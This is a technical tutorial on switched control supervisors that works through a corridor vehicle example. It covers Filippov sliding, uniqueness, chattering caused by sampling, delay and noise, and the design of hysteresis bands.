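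Inertia changes whether the state crosses a switching surface or slides along it. Suppose that the controllers set the vehicle's sideways acceleration, +1 m/s² for the task policy and −1 m/s² for the fallback, and that the supervisor still switches at x = 0.9. The rate of change of S is now the sideways speed v, which is the same just before and just after a switch, so the vehicle crosses the line instead of sliding along it. This is Cortés's "nonsmooth harmonic oscillator", in which |x − 0.9| + v²/2 stays constant. If the vehicle crosses the line at 0.4 m/s, it oscillates forever, reaching 0.08 m on either side of the line and switching controllers every 0.8 s.

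Sliding returns if the switching surface also depends on speed. Let S = (x − 0.9) + v, where v is the sideways distance in metres covered in one second. S then changes at a rate of v + 1 under the task policy and v − 1 under the fallback. When the sideways speed is below 1 m/s, these rates have opposite signs and both policies push the state onto the surface. On the surface, v = −(x − 0.9), so the distance to the line shrinks by a factor of e every second and the vehicle never overshoots. A supervisor that switches on a combination of distance and closing speed can therefore produce sliding even if a distance threshold alone would only make the vehicle oscillate.

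### Existence and uniqueness

According to Cortés, a Filippov solution exists from every starting point if the field is measurable and stays bounded near every state. Both conditions are mild, and any field an engineer would write down meets the first. The corridor meets both, so it has a solution from every starting point.

Uniqueness requires a further condition. *On the stability of boundary equilibria in Filippov systems* (2021) states that for two smooth modes, solutions can branch only at a point of the surface where neither velocity points towards it. In *A New Solution Concept and Family of Relaxations for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Westenbroek, Gonzalez and Sastry (2018) make the corresponding assumption that at every point either a is positive or b is negative. This holds at crossing and sliding points but not at escaping points.

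This uniqueness holds only forward in time. Vehicles that reach the line at different moments can later be at the same point with the same velocity, so a sliding vehicle's position isn't enough to determine how long it has been on the line.

A more general test for uniqueness, the one-sided Lipschitz condition, limits how fast two nearby solutions can move apart. It is often too strict for supervisors. Thuan and Camlibel (2012), in *On the existence, uniqueness and nature of Carathéodory and Filippov solutions*, study two-mode *piecewise affine* systems, in which the surface is flat and each mode's velocity is a matrix times the state plus a constant vector. They show that these systems meet the condition only if the jump in velocity at the surface is perpendicular to it. The jump in the corridor is (1, 1) − (−2, 0) = (3, 1), which isn't perpendicular to the line because the fallback also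 stops the forward motion. The corridor therefore fails the condition even though its solutions are unique.

Solutions may also branch where both velocities are tangent to the surface. *Model reduction of non-densely defined piecewise-smooth systems in Banach spaces* (2015) points out that every average of the two is then tangent too, so Filippov's rule does not select one. Thuan and Camlibel give an example in which the controller sets the rate of change of an object's acceleration to −1 when its position is positive and to +1 when it is negative. Infinitely many Filippov solutions start from rest at zero, even though the controller always seems to push the object back towards zero.

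More than two modes can meet where several surfaces intersect, and *Extended Hybrid Model Reference Adaptive Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2015) notes that the weights there are generally underdetermined. For example, a drone in a tunnel might have one switching surface for its sideways position and another for its height. In each of the four regions, the active controller moves the drone back towards both surfaces at 1 m/s. Only in two diagonally opposite regions does it also fly the drone forward, at 1 m/s. Where the surfaces meet, the four weights must satisfy only three equations, because they must add up to 1 and make the sideways and vertical velocities cancel. Filippov's rule therefore allows any forward speed between 0 and 1 m/s, so a designer who combines two separate safety monitors can't predict the drone's progress from this rule alone.

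Smoothing the jump selects one solution, but which one can depend on the smoothing. Westenbroek and colleagues (2018) replace the jump with a gradual transition between the two velocities over a strip of width proportional to ε. If at least one velocity points towards the surface everywhere, the smoothed path differs from the Filippov solution by at most a constant times ε. Without this assumption, the smoothed paths still converge to a limit for any given shape of transition. In Cortés's field with velocities −1 and +1, a state at x = 0 stays there forever if the transition gives both sides equal weight at that point, but moves right if the right side has slightly more weight.

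#### Ruling out Zeno behavior

For two-mode piecewise affine systems, Thuan and Camlibel also give a condition that excludes Zeno behavior. Let S be the linear function that defines the surface. For each mode, list S and its successive time derivatives, up to the order at which further derivatives add no new information. This order must be the same in both modes. The condition has two parts:

- One fixed matrix M converts the second mode's list into the first mode's list at every state. M is lower triangular, meaning that each entry of the new list depends only on the same and earlier entries of the old one, and its diagonal elements are positive.
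- At any state where all the entries are zero, both modes have the same velocity.

The shape of M ensures that the first nonzero entry has the same sign in both lists. Both modes therefore always move the state to the same side of the surface, so a switch is never immediately reversed. In the corridor, the first derivative of S is 1 under the task policy and −2 under the fallback. The diagonal element of M that converts −2 into 1 is −1/2, so the condition fails.

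Thuan and Camlibel count every instant of sliding as a switching time, so their condition excludes sliding as well as accumulating switches. The condition is sufficient, but they do not claim it is necessary. It also conflicts with the purpose of many supervisors, because a task policy that drives the state toward a limit and a fallback that drives it away cannot cross the switching surface in the same direction.

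### Stable controllers and unstable sliding

A velocity that averages two stable controllers need not be stable itself. Take a state (x₁, x₂) and the two linear controllers ẋ = A₁x and ẋ = A₂x with

A₁ = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [4, −1]].

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are −1, so either controller alone brings every state to the origin. The supervisor uses A₁ where |x₁| < |x₂| and A₂ elsewhere. The switching surface consists of the two diagonals, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂.

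At a point (s, s) on the first diagonal, A₁ gives the velocity (3s, −s) and A₂ gives (−s, 3s). For positive s, the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at the rate 4s under A₁, which acts where the difference is negative, and at −4s under A₂, which acts where it is positive. Both push the state onto the diagonal, and the same holds for negative s. The rates have equal size, so each controller has weight 1/2 and the state follows the average matrix

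(A₁ + A₂)/2 = [[−1, 2], [2, −1]].

The eigenvalue of this matrix along x₁ = x₂ is +1, so the state grows as e^t. A run from (0, 1) reaches the diagonal at t = 0.25, when both coordinates are about 0.78. At t = 5 they are about 90.

The cause is temporary growth under each controller. A₁ shrinks x₂ but adds 4x₂ to the rate of change of x₁. Starting from (0, 1), A₁ alone raises x₁ to about 1.47 before x₁ also decays. The supervisor uses A₁ exactly where x₂ is the larger coordinate, which is where x₂ increases x₁ most strongly, and switches to A₂ before x₁ starts to decay.

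On the other diagonal, at (s, −s), both controllers push the state away from the line, so the line is escaping. A Filippov solution can still stay on it, where the average matrix has the eigenvalue −3 and the state shrinks to the origin as e^(−3t). Other solutions from the same point leave the line. From (1, −1), a solution can leave immediately on either side, reach the first diagonal after half a time unit at about (0.61, 0.61) or (−0.61, −0.61), and grow from there. Only the solution that stays on the line converges, and an arbitrarily small disturbance is enough to push the state off it.

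Lu and Zhang (2015) give a similar example in *A Piecewise Smooth Control-Lyapunov Function Framework for Switching Stabilization*. Their supervisor switches between two stable matrices on the line x₁ = 0, whose upper half attracts the state from both sides. The state slides along this half, where the average velocity makes x₂ grow as e^(2t). The system would be stable if it never slid, but the state grew without bound in simulations with two different hysteresis bands. When they assigned the same matrices to different regions, the growing motion lay on a repelling line. Solutions that started away from this line converged, and so did a simulation that started on the line and used a hysteresis band.

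Lu and Zhang conclude that a stability proof should include sliding on attractive surfaces but may ignore it on repelling ones. *Refracting Filippov systems* is stricter and counts an equilibrium as stable only if all Filippov solutions that start near it stay near it. Cortés calls a property *strong* if all solutions from each starting state have it and *weak* if at least one does. In the two-matrix example, convergence from (1, −1) is only weak, so proving that a convergent solution exists would have no practical value.

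### Averaging velocities or commands

Filippov's average combines the velocities of the two modes. *Equivalent control*, an alternative associated with the control theorist Vadim Utkin, uses an intermediate command instead. Suppose the velocity depends on a command u, which is +1 on one side of the surface and −1 on the other. The method is to solve for the value of u between −1 and +1 that keeps the state on the surface, then use the velocity that this value would produce.

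The two methods agree if the dynamics are *affine* in the command, which means that the velocity is a fixed part plus a part proportional to u. Otherwise they can differ sharply. Bonet, Seara and colleagues (2016), in *A unified approach to explain contrary effects of hysteresis and smoothing*, discuss an example from Filippov and Utkin themselves:

ẋ = 0.3 + u³, ẏ = −0.5 − u, with u = +1 for y > 0 and u = −1 for y < 0.

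The velocities on the two sides are (1.3, −1.5) and (−0.7, 0.5), so both point towards the line y = 0. Filippov's average has weights 1/4 and 3/4 and gives ẋ = −0.2, which is motion to the left. The equivalent control is u = −0.5, which gives ẋ = 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175, or motion to the right.

Filippov's average and equivalent control can give different speeds along the wall. Suppose a vehicle drives at a constant 1 m/s, and that the task policy steers it 60 degrees towards the wall and the fallback 60 degrees away, both measured from the direction parallel to the wall. The two velocities are about (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5). Their Filippov average is (0, 0.5), which is the average velocity of a vehicle that zigzags quickly between the two headings. Equivalent control instead steers the vehicle parallel to the wall, so it advances twice as fast, at (0, 1).

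Bonet and colleagues prove that the correct method depends on how the switch is implemented. If the switch has a small amount of hysteresis, the motion stays close to Filippov's solution. If the command changes smoothly from one value to the other across a thin layer, the motion stays close to the equivalent-control solution. Westenbroek and colleagues (2018) also use smoothing, but theirs leads to Filippov's solution because they blend velocities rather than commands. *Smoothing tautologies, hidden dynamics, and sigmoid asymptotics for piecewise smooth systems* (2015) points out that, in general, smoothing only preserves the combination the modeler wrote down, and gives a case in which Filippov's combination slides in the opposite direction to the system it is meant to represent. Filippov's average is appropriate for a supervisor that always passes on one controller's complete command.

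### Safety on the surface

*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) defines a controller as safe if all Filippov solutions that start in the safe set remain in it. The corridor's controller meets this definition for the set x ≤ 0.9. To leave the set, a solution would need x to rise while above 0.9, but there x can only fall, at 2 m/s. Ideal sliding therefore keeps the vehicle on the boundary. The set must be closed, so that it includes the boundary on which the vehicle slides. A real supervisor switches at a finite rate and overshoots, so a margin beyond the boundary is still necessary.

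This proof uses the velocity outside the set. *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (2019) emphasizes that conditions on the boundary alone are not enough in general to keep all solutions inside. One of Cortés's examples of nonunique solutions shows why. Suppose ẋ = √|x| and the safe set is x ≤ 0. The velocity is zero at x = 0, so the state can stay there, but x = t²/4 is also a solution from that point and leaves the set immediately. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) likewise warns that some solutions might leave the safe set when solutions are not unique, and gives a sufficient condition that covers all Filippov solutions but may be stricter than necessary.

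The two-matrix example shows that staying safe does not imply stability. If the safe set consists of the states with |x₁| ≤ |x₂|, a state that slides along x₁ = x₂ stays on the set's boundary while growing without limit. It could not do so if the safe set were bounded. However, some solutions from the escaping diagonal leave the set for half a time unit before returning.

Sliding can also stall the task while every safety condition holds. Suppose a side wind that strengthens along the corridor pushes the vehicle towards the wall at 0.2y m/s. The fallback still moves the vehicle away from the wall wherever y < 10. On the line, the fallback's weight is (1 + 0.2y)/3, which leaves a forward speed of (2 − 0.2y)/3. The vehicle slows down as it approaches y = 10 and never reaches it. After 45 s on the line, it is about half a metre short. It is still safe, but sliding has carried it to where the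 fallback is weakest and can move it away from the wall at only about 0.1 m/s.

Stalling can also occur without switching. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filters that correct the task policy's command, rather than hand over control, so that a safety function such as h cannot fall too fast. Even when the task policy would reach its goal on its own, these filters can create resting points elsewhere, and in general they can also let the state grow without bound. Under the paper's assumptions, a bounded unsafe set, such as a single obstacle, always produces an odd number of these resting points, so there is at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, which most nearby paths eventually leave. The paper also gives examples in which an unwanted resting point is asymptotically stable, so a machine that comes close enough stays there.

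## Why real supervisors chatter: sampling, delay, noise and model error

Zeno executions and ideal sliding both need a supervisor that can switch at any instant. A computer can switch only when it makes a decision, which happens at fixed intervals. With a decision period of T seconds, it can switch at most t/T + 1 times in any t seconds, so it can't switch infinitely often in a finite time, whatever the controllers are. A sampled supervisor chatters where the ideal model predicts sliding.

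### The corridor with a decision every 0.01 s

Suppose the corridor's supervisor selects a controller every 0.01 s and runs it until the next selection. In one step, the task policy moves the vehicle 0.01 m towards the wall and 0.01 m forward, while the fallback moves it 0.02 m away from the wall. The vehicle starts at x = 0.895.

| Time (s) | x (m) | Controller for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.895 | task policy |
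| 0.01 | 0.905 | fallback |
| 0.02 | 0.885 | task policy |
| 0.03 | 0.895 | task policy |
| 0.04 | 0.905 | fallback |

The pattern of two task steps and one fallback step repeats every 0.03 s, with two switches per repetition, or about 67 per second. The fallback runs 1/3 of the time and the vehicle advances at 2/3 m/s, exactly as in the sliding mode. From any other starting point below the line, x also stays below 0.91, since the task policy starts a step only when x is below 0.9.

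The pattern is this regular only because the fallback is exactly twice as fast as the task policy. In the lecture slides *Sliding Mode Control*, Usai (2016) describes the motion between samples as almost unpredictable except for its largest deviation from the surface, and mentions cases of chaotic motion. A designer can therefore rely on the bound of 0.91 but not on a particular sequence of switches.

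*The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* (Pérez-Ventura, 2025) simulates a *relay*, a controller that commands one of two fixed values depending on the sign of an error. The relay commands +5 or −5, a disturbance of up to 1 acts on the error, and the time step is 0.0001 s. The relay switches about as fast as the step allows, and the error stays within 6 times the step, which is the farthest it can move in one step at its maximum speed of 6.

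A shorter decision period narrows the band but speeds up the switching. With a decision every 0.001 s, the corridor vehicle stays ten times closer to the line and switches ten times as often, but its total sideways travel stays at 4/3 m per second. Levant (2010), in *Chattering Analysis*, classifies chattering by this kind of total, which he interprets as the energy the motion would lose to an imaginary friction force of constant size. Chattering is *infinitesimal* if the total vanishes as the switching imperfections shrink to zero, *bounded* if the total stays finite without vanishing, and *unbounded* if it grows without limit. He considers bounded and unbounded chattering potentially destructive.

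The chattering in the corridor is bounded, and Levant proves that this holds for ordinary sliding modes in general. Only a smaller jump between the two commands reduces the chattering. A fallback that moves away from the wall at 0.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s would halve the sideways travel to 2/3 m per second, but also halve the vehicle's forward speed.

Sampling also weakens filters that correct the task policy's command instead of replacing it. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that such a filter checks its safety condition only at the sampling instant, but the command stays in force until the next one. In their simulation, the state left the safe set even though the filter recalculated the command every 0.001 s. The system had reached states where the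 command has no immediate effect on the safety function. Every command passes the check in those states, so the filter let the task policy's command through unchanged. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) derives an upper limit on the sampling time that keeps such a filter safe.

### Delays and fast dynamics outside the model

Usai names digital implementation as the most common source of switching delay, but actuators also add delay. Suppose the corridor's supervisor monitors x continuously, but each change of controller takes effect τ seconds late. The vehicle then overshoots the line by τ metres on the wall side and 2τ metres on the other. The fallback takes τ/2 to return it to the line and the task policy takes 2τ, and each then stays active for another τ. A full cycle lasts 4.5τ, and the fallback is again active for one third of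 it. With τ = 0.05 s, x moves between 0.80 and 0.95 and the supervisor switches about nine times per second.

When the machine has inertia, a delay can make the oscillation grow. In the version of the corridor with a sideways acceleration of +1 or −1 m/s², a vehicle that crossed the line at 0.4 m/s without delay stayed within 0.08 m of it. With a delay of 0.01 s, the old controller keeps accelerating the vehicle away from the line after each crossing, which adds about 0.02 m/s to its speed at the next one. The first swing reaches 0.088 m beyond the line. The next swing towards the wall would reach 0.105 m, so the vehicle hits the wall, which is 0.1 m from the line.

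*Chattering suppression methods in sliding mode control systems* (Lee and Utkin, 2007) traces chattering to actuator and sensor dynamics missing from the designer's model. A real actuator approaches its commanded value gradually. Pérez-Ventura adds an actuator with a time constant of 0.05 s to his relay simulation and applies a constant disturbance of 1. The error then oscillates with an amplitude of 0.163 and a period of 0.327 s, whereas without the actuator it stayed within 0.0006. A faster clock would hardly help, because the actuator now sets the period of the oscillation. The control still averages 0.9994, almost exactly the value needed to cancel the disturbance, but the center of the oscillation shifts by 0.045 in the direction of the disturbance.

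The number of lags between the switch and the monitored quantity also affects chattering. Usai gives the example of a relay that switches an electric motor's voltage between +24 and −24 volts. If the relay responds to the motor's angle, he predicts a lasting oscillation of 0.176 radians, or about 10 degrees, at nearly 6 cycles per second. If it responds to the motor's speed, the oscillation dies out. Angle is the integral of speed, and this extra integration is enough to sustain the oscillation. A supervisor that monitors only the position of a heavy machine is in the same situation as the relay that responds to angle.

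### Measurement noise and the safety margin

Noise changes where the supervisor switches. If the corridor's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.03 m and the supervisor decides every 0.01 s, the vehicle may be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.94. Usai likewise puts the error of an ordinary sliding mode at the same order as the noise.

The dwell times become irregular, but noise can't raise the long-run switching rate in the corridor above 67 per second, because the fallback still takes one step in three on average and each period of fallback control accounts for only two switches. Noise can have a larger effect at a surface that the state only crosses. A vehicle crossing such a line at 0.1 m/s spends 0.6 s within 0.03 m of it, so about 60 consecutive decisions could select either policy.

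The three effects add up. For the vehicle without inertia, the largest overshoot is its speed towards the wall times the sum of the decision period and the delay, plus the sensor error. With the figures above, this is 1 × (0.01 + 0.05) + 0.03 = 0.09 m, which leaves one centimetre of the margin. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for physical machines, requires enough lead time for sensing and switching delays before a backup takes over, and a rule for returning control that avoids excessive switching.

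### Wear, lost progress and invalid error bounds

Chattering can damage a machine that never leaves the safe set. Besides wear, Pérez-Ventura lists thermal stress in power electronics and, in extreme cases, structural damage through resonance. IEEE's topic page *Sliding Mode Control* also lists higher energy consumption. According to *Chattering analysis of Lipschitz continuous sliding-mode controllers* (2020), the amplitude and frequency of the oscillation are enough to calculate the average power it consumes.

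The task can also fail. In the ideal corridor the vehicle advances at 2/3 m/s however often the supervisor switches, but this assumes that the task policy drives at full speed as soon as it takes control. Suppose it steers immediately but needs 0.02 s to restart the forward drive each time it regains control. In the pattern above it never has control for longer than 0.02 s at a time, so the vehicle stays safe but makes no progress.

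Chattering can also invalidate a safety proof. Proofs for real machines usually assume that the actual motion differs from the model by no more than a fixed bound. Engineers may estimate this bound by running each controller separately, with commands that change slowly. At 67 switches per second, the command goes back and forth about 33 times per second. If part of the machine has a natural frequency near 33 cycles per second and damping at 1% of the critical value, a sinusoidal force at that frequency moves it about 50 times as far as a slowly applied force of the same strength. The error may then exceed the measured bound, and the proof would no longer apply. Tests of the error bound should therefore include rapid switching between the controllers.

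### Numerical chattering

Some chattering exists only in the simulation. *Implicit Euler numerical simulations of sliding mode systems* (Acary and Brogliato, 2009) examines the simplest case, in which a state x moves towards zero at speed 1 from either side. The exact solution reaches zero and stays there. The *explicit Euler* method takes the velocity at the start of each time step and applies it for the whole step. With a step of 0.1 s, it moves the state from 0.04 to −0.06, then back to 0.04, and so on forever.

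The *implicit Euler* method uses the velocity at the end of the step, and at x = 0 it allows any velocity between −1 and 1. From x = 0.04, the only consistent velocity is −0.4, which takes the state exactly to zero. In the next step the velocity is zero, so the state stays there. Acary and Brogliato prove that this works for any step size. Their method also handles intersecting surfaces and continues past Zeno times.

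An explicit simulation of the corridor with a step of 0.01 s produces the same positions as the table above. These positions are correct if the real supervisor decides every 0.01 s. In that case, an implicit method that put the vehicle on the line would hide real chattering. If the engineer meant to simulate a continuous supervisor, the oscillation is a numerical artifact. The engineer can tell the two apart by shortening the simulation step while keeping the supervisor's decision period and the sensor and actuator models fixed. This raises the frequency of numerical chattering but not of physical chattering.

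The implicit calculation can also serve as a controller, since it needs only the present state, a model and the sampling time. *Analysis of explicit and implicit discrete-time equivalent-control based sliding mode controllers* (2013) reports simulations in which the explicit version of the switching term chattered and the implicit version did not. *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (2026) is a more recent study of such controllers. In the corridor, the method would need a sideways velocity of 0.5 m/s to get from x = 0.895 to the line in one step, and then zero, but the supervisor can choose only 1 or −2 m/s.

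### Boundary layers and higher-order sliding modes

Hanan, Jbara and Levant (2023) name three main remedies for chattering: special discretization, smoothing the jump in the command, and putting an integrator between the switch and the machine.

Smoothing creates a *boundary layer*, a strip around the surface in which the command changes gradually from one value to the other. In the corridor, if the velocity changes linearly from the task policy's to the fallback's across a strip of width d, the sideways velocities cancel along a line within the strip, and the vehicle can drive straight ahead on that line at 2/3 m/s. With a decision every 0.01 s, each step multiplies the vehicle's distance from the line by 1 − 0.03/d. If d = 0.02 m, the factor is −0.5 and the oscillation dies out. If d is below 0.015 m, the factor is below −1, so small deviations grow and the vehicle chatters again.

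*Chattering in sliding mode control systems with boundary layer approximation* similarly finds that, with unmodelled dynamics, the layer eliminates chattering only if the command changes gently enough across it, and this gentler change may worsen performance. Noise also limits the layer, because a sensor error of 0.03 m exceeds its full 0.02 m width and can still make the blended command jump between its extremes. In Levant's noisy pendulum simulation, a steep boundary layer chattered practically as much as a relay.

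In an ordinary sliding mode, the function S that defines the surface stays at zero while its first derivative jumps. A *higher-order sliding mode* of order r also keeps the first r − 1 derivatives at zero, so only the r-th one jumps. *Higher-order sliding modes, differentiation and output-feedback control* (Levant, 2003) shows that the error can shrink as fast as the r-th power of the sampling interval, so with r = 2, halving the interval can reduce the error to a quarter. *Accuracy of Homogeneous Sliding Modes in the Presence of Fast Actuators* (Levant and Fridman, 2010) shows that higher orders are also less sensitive to fast actuators that the model ignores.

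To protect the machine itself, the controller switches the command's rate of change, which an integrator turns into a continuous command. Levant's *Chattering Analysis* proves that small noise, small delays and fast stable actuators then cause only infinitesimal chattering. In one of its examples, an aircraft's tail surface chattered in simulation under a high-gain linear controller. A third-order sliding controller removed the dangerous chattering and later went into the operational system. However, the controller needs derivatives of S, and estimating them amplifies sensor noise.

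*Design and Application of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control* (2025) describes chattering in real sliding modes as unavoidable. Its second-order controller switches the command directly, without the added integrator, and *Chattering Analysis* also finds bounded chattering in that case, so the two works differ less than they seem to.

All these methods need commands between those of the two controllers, or control over how fast the command changes. A supervisor with two fixed controllers can only pass on one controller's command or the other's, unchanged. A smoothing filter after the supervisor would be gentler on the actuators, but it would also delay the effect of each decision and let the vehicle travel further past the line. Lee and Utkin use a hysteresis loop to control the chattering frequency in systems where their other methods do not apply. A supervisor can do this too,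 because hysteresis changes the timing of the switches without altering either controller's commands.

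## Hysteresis bands: placement, width and remaining oscillation

A hysteresis band replaces the single threshold with two. In the corridor, the supervisor can still call the fallback at x = 0.9 but wait until x has fallen to 0.8 before it returns control to the task policy. At every decision it goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the position x and the stored mode.
2. If the mode is "task policy" and x ≥ 0.9, it changes the mode to "fallback".
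3. If the mode is "fallback" and x ≤ 0.8, it changes the mode to "task policy".
4. In all other cases it leaves the mode alone.
5. It passes on the command of the controller that the mode names.

This supervisor is latched, so it needs one bit of memory to store the mode. At x = 0.85, the vehicle has to continue towards the wall if it is coming from 0.8, and away from the wall if it is coming from 0.9. A rule based on x alone would assign one controller to each position, which would again create a single switching line wherever the assignment changed.

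In *Quasi-Optimal Robust Stabilization of Control Systems*, Prieur and Trélat treat the stored mode as part of the state, as in a hybrid automaton. In the corridor, a switch changes the state from (0.9, task policy) to (0.9, fallback). The mode can't change again until the vehicle has moved 0.1 m, which prevents the endless switching at a single instant that equal thresholds allow.

### Placing the band on the safe side

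The safety argument for the corridor depends only on where the fallback takes over, so the call threshold stays at 0.9 and only the return threshold moves. If a designer instead centered the band on 0.9, from 0.85 to 0.95, the vehicle would reach 0.95 every cycle and lose half its margin to the wall.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the same principle for a supervisor that guards a neural network. The choice of return condition does not affect safety, provided that no state satisfies both the return condition and the call condition. They note that in the original Simplex architecture, the task policy stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. Without that intervention, the band is in effect infinitely wide and the system switches at most once.

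A band on the safe side does not protect against late switching. If every change of controller takes effect 0.05 s late, the vehicle still reaches 0.95, as it did with a single threshold. With the band, it turns back at 0.7 instead of 0.8, which lengthens the cycle from 0.225 s to 0.375 s, but the margin at the wall is the same, and only an earlier call threshold can increase it.

The fallback must also be able to reach the return threshold. If it only stopped the vehicle, the vehicle would stay at x = 0.9 forever, safe but making no progress. The fallback that Phan and colleagues designed for a small rover therefore stops, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading, and drives until the return condition holds.

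### Switching rate and width

The task policy takes 0.1 s to bring the vehicle from 0.8 to 0.9, and the fallback takes 0.05 s to bring it back. Each 0.15 s cycle contains two switches, which makes 13.3 switches per second. The supervisor with a single threshold and a decision every 0.01 s switched about 67 times per second. If the two-threshold supervisor also decides every 0.01 s, it detects each crossing slightly late. Starting again from x = 0.895, the vehicle then reverses at 0.905 and 0.785, and the rate falls to 11 switches per second.

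The vehicle advances 0.1 m in each cycle of 0.15 s, so its average forward speed is 2/3 m/s, exactly as in ideal sliding. To see why, let H be the width of the band, u the speed towards the wall under the task policy and v the speed away from it under the fallback. A cycle lasts H/u + H/v, and the fallback's share of it is

(H/v) / (H/u + H/v) = u / (u + v).

H cancels, leaving the fallback's weight in Filippov's average. The band changes how often the supervisor switches but not how it divides the time between the controllers, as long as the speeds are constant across the band.

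A wider band can still help if each switch carries its own penalty, such as the 0.02 s the forward drive takes to restart. With a single threshold and a decision every 0.01 s, this restart stopped all progress. The next table gives the vehicle's forward speed with the restart included for several return thresholds, with the call threshold at 0.9 and continuous monitoring. The last column gives the share of time the vehicle spends within 0.05 m of the call line.

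| Return threshold | Band width (m) | Switches per second | Forward speed (m/s) | Time near the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 26.7 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.63 | 12.5% |

The gain in speed levels off quickly, since no width can raise it above 2/3 m/s. But the time near the line halves with every doubling of the width. This matters if the vehicle has to do its task there, such as inspecting the wall with a short-range sensor.

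Wide bands also have a drawback when the fallback is rarely called. If the task policy normally drives parallel to the wall and only an occasional gust pushes the vehicle to the line, a fallback with a 0.4 m band carries it to x = 0.5 after each gust. The fallback then has control for 0.2 s, instead of 0.05 s with a 0.1 m band, and the task policy has to steer the vehicle back to its old course from four times as far away.

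### Measurement noise and the minimum dwell time

Suppose the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.03 m. The supervisor switches to the fallback when the reading reaches 0.9 m, so the true position can then be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.93 m. In the worst case, 0.93 m, 0.07 m of the margin remains. The supervisor returns control to the task policy at a reading of 0.8 m, when the true position can be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83 m.

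Two switches come closest together if the call happens at 0.87 and the return at 0.83. The vehicle still has to cover 0.04 m between them, which takes the fallback at least 0.02 s and the task policy at least 0.04 s. In general, if the error is at most n,

minimum dwell time = (H − 2n) / speed,

where the speed is the largest at which the active controller can move the state through the band.

The formula also gives the band width needed for a required dwell time. If each controller must stay in charge for at least 0.05 s, the faster one, the fallback, determines the width. It covers 0.1 m in that time, so the band must be at least 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.16 m wide. When n exceeds H/2, there is no minimum dwell time. For example, with a return threshold of 0.85, a vehicle at a true position of 0.875 can produce readings that trigger either switch, so the mode may change at every decision.

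The kind of error determines how close the dwell times come to the minimum. A constant offset moves both thresholds by the same distance, which reduces the safety margin but leaves the dwell times unchanged. Errors that vary from one reading to the next make the supervisor switch early, because a single reading beyond the threshold triggers a switch. At 1 m/s and one decision every 0.01 s, the supervisor takes about six readings while the vehicle moves from 0.87 to 0.93, and any of them may trigger the call. If both switches always came as early as possible, a cycle would last 0.06 s and the rate would rise from 13.3 to 33 switches per second. Averaging several readings reduces the variable error but adds a delay, which uses up safety margin at the call threshold.

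### What the band leaves unchanged

In each cycle the vehicle travels 0.1 m towards the wall and 0.1 m back, which amounts to 4/3 m of sideways travel per second, the same as with a single threshold. Lowering the switching rate therefore reduces wear that depends on the number of reversals, but not wear that depends on the distance travelled.

A narrow band also leaves the average drift along the surface almost unchanged, so any instability in that drift remains. In the two-matrix example, where two stable controllers combine into an unstable sliding motion, a narrow band makes the state zigzag outwards at almost the rate of ideal sliding. If each controller keeps control until one coordinate is r times the other, the growth stops only when r is about 8.8 or more. A designer should check the averaged motion before adding a band, because a lower switching rate can make a diverging system look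 more stable.

Whether the oscillation continues depends on where the controllers steer the state. Prieur and Trélat use hysteresis in a problem where the task controller leads away from the surface. They aim to bring a system to a target point in nearly the shortest possible time, under some conditions on the system. The time-optimal command changes abruptly on a set S, so a small measurement error there could change the command. In a thin neighborhood of S, other controllers drive the state out within a chosen time ε. Outside it, the time-optimal controller takes over, and its paths keep a distance from S, which leaves room for a hysteresis band.

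Prieur and Trélat prove that, for any bounded region of starting points, the system reaches the target at most ε later than the optimum, even with small measurement errors and disturbances. The size of the errors it tolerates depends on the position and may shrink to zero at the target. They do not expect the result to hold for all starting points at once, because measurement errors could accumulate and slow the approach. In the corridor, by contrast, the task policy steers straight back to the call line each time, so a band can only slow the oscillation.

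### Bands defined by a ratio

The corridor's band has a fixed width in metres. A supervisor that compares two quantities, such as the predicted costs of two controllers, may use a ratio instead and switch when the active controller's cost is at least 10% above the other's. This rule has the advantage of not depending on the units or overall size of the costs. But the band shrinks to nothing as both costs approach zero, and the measurement errors usually do not shrink with it. If each cost can be wrong by 0.01 and the true costs are equal, errors alone can trigger switches in both directions once the costs are below 0.21.

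The control theorists João Hespanha, Daniel Liberzon and A. Stephen Morse analyzed a ratio rule known as *scale-independent hysteresis*. Their supervisor chooses among m controllers for a system whose exact dynamics are unknown. Each controller p has a monitoring signal μ_p, for example the accumulated prediction error of the model that the controller assumes. The supervisor starts with the controller whose signal is smallest. It keeps the active controller q until

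μ_q ≥ (1 + h)·min μ_p,

where h is a positive constant, and then switches to the controller whose signal is smallest at that moment. Multiplying all signals by the same positive number changes none of these decisions, hence the name.

The number of switches has an upper bound if the signals never decrease and all start above zero. When the supervisor selects a controller, that controller's signal is the smallest. When the supervisor drops the controller, that signal is at least 1 + h times the smallest signal at that time, which is no lower than the smallest signal at selection. The controller's signal therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + h each time the controller is selected and then dropped.

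After N switches, one of the m controllers must have completed at least N/m turns. At the start of its latest completed turn its signal was the smallest, so it was no larger than any signal is now. Comparing this value with the smallest starting value gives, for every controller l,

N ≤ m + m · ln( μ_l(t) / min μ_p(0) ) / ln(1 + h).

With two controllers and h = 0.5, at most 13 switches can occur while at least one signal remains below ten times the smallest starting value. With h = 0.1, the limit is 50. If one signal stays bounded, which happens when one of the models is good enough, the switching eventually stops.

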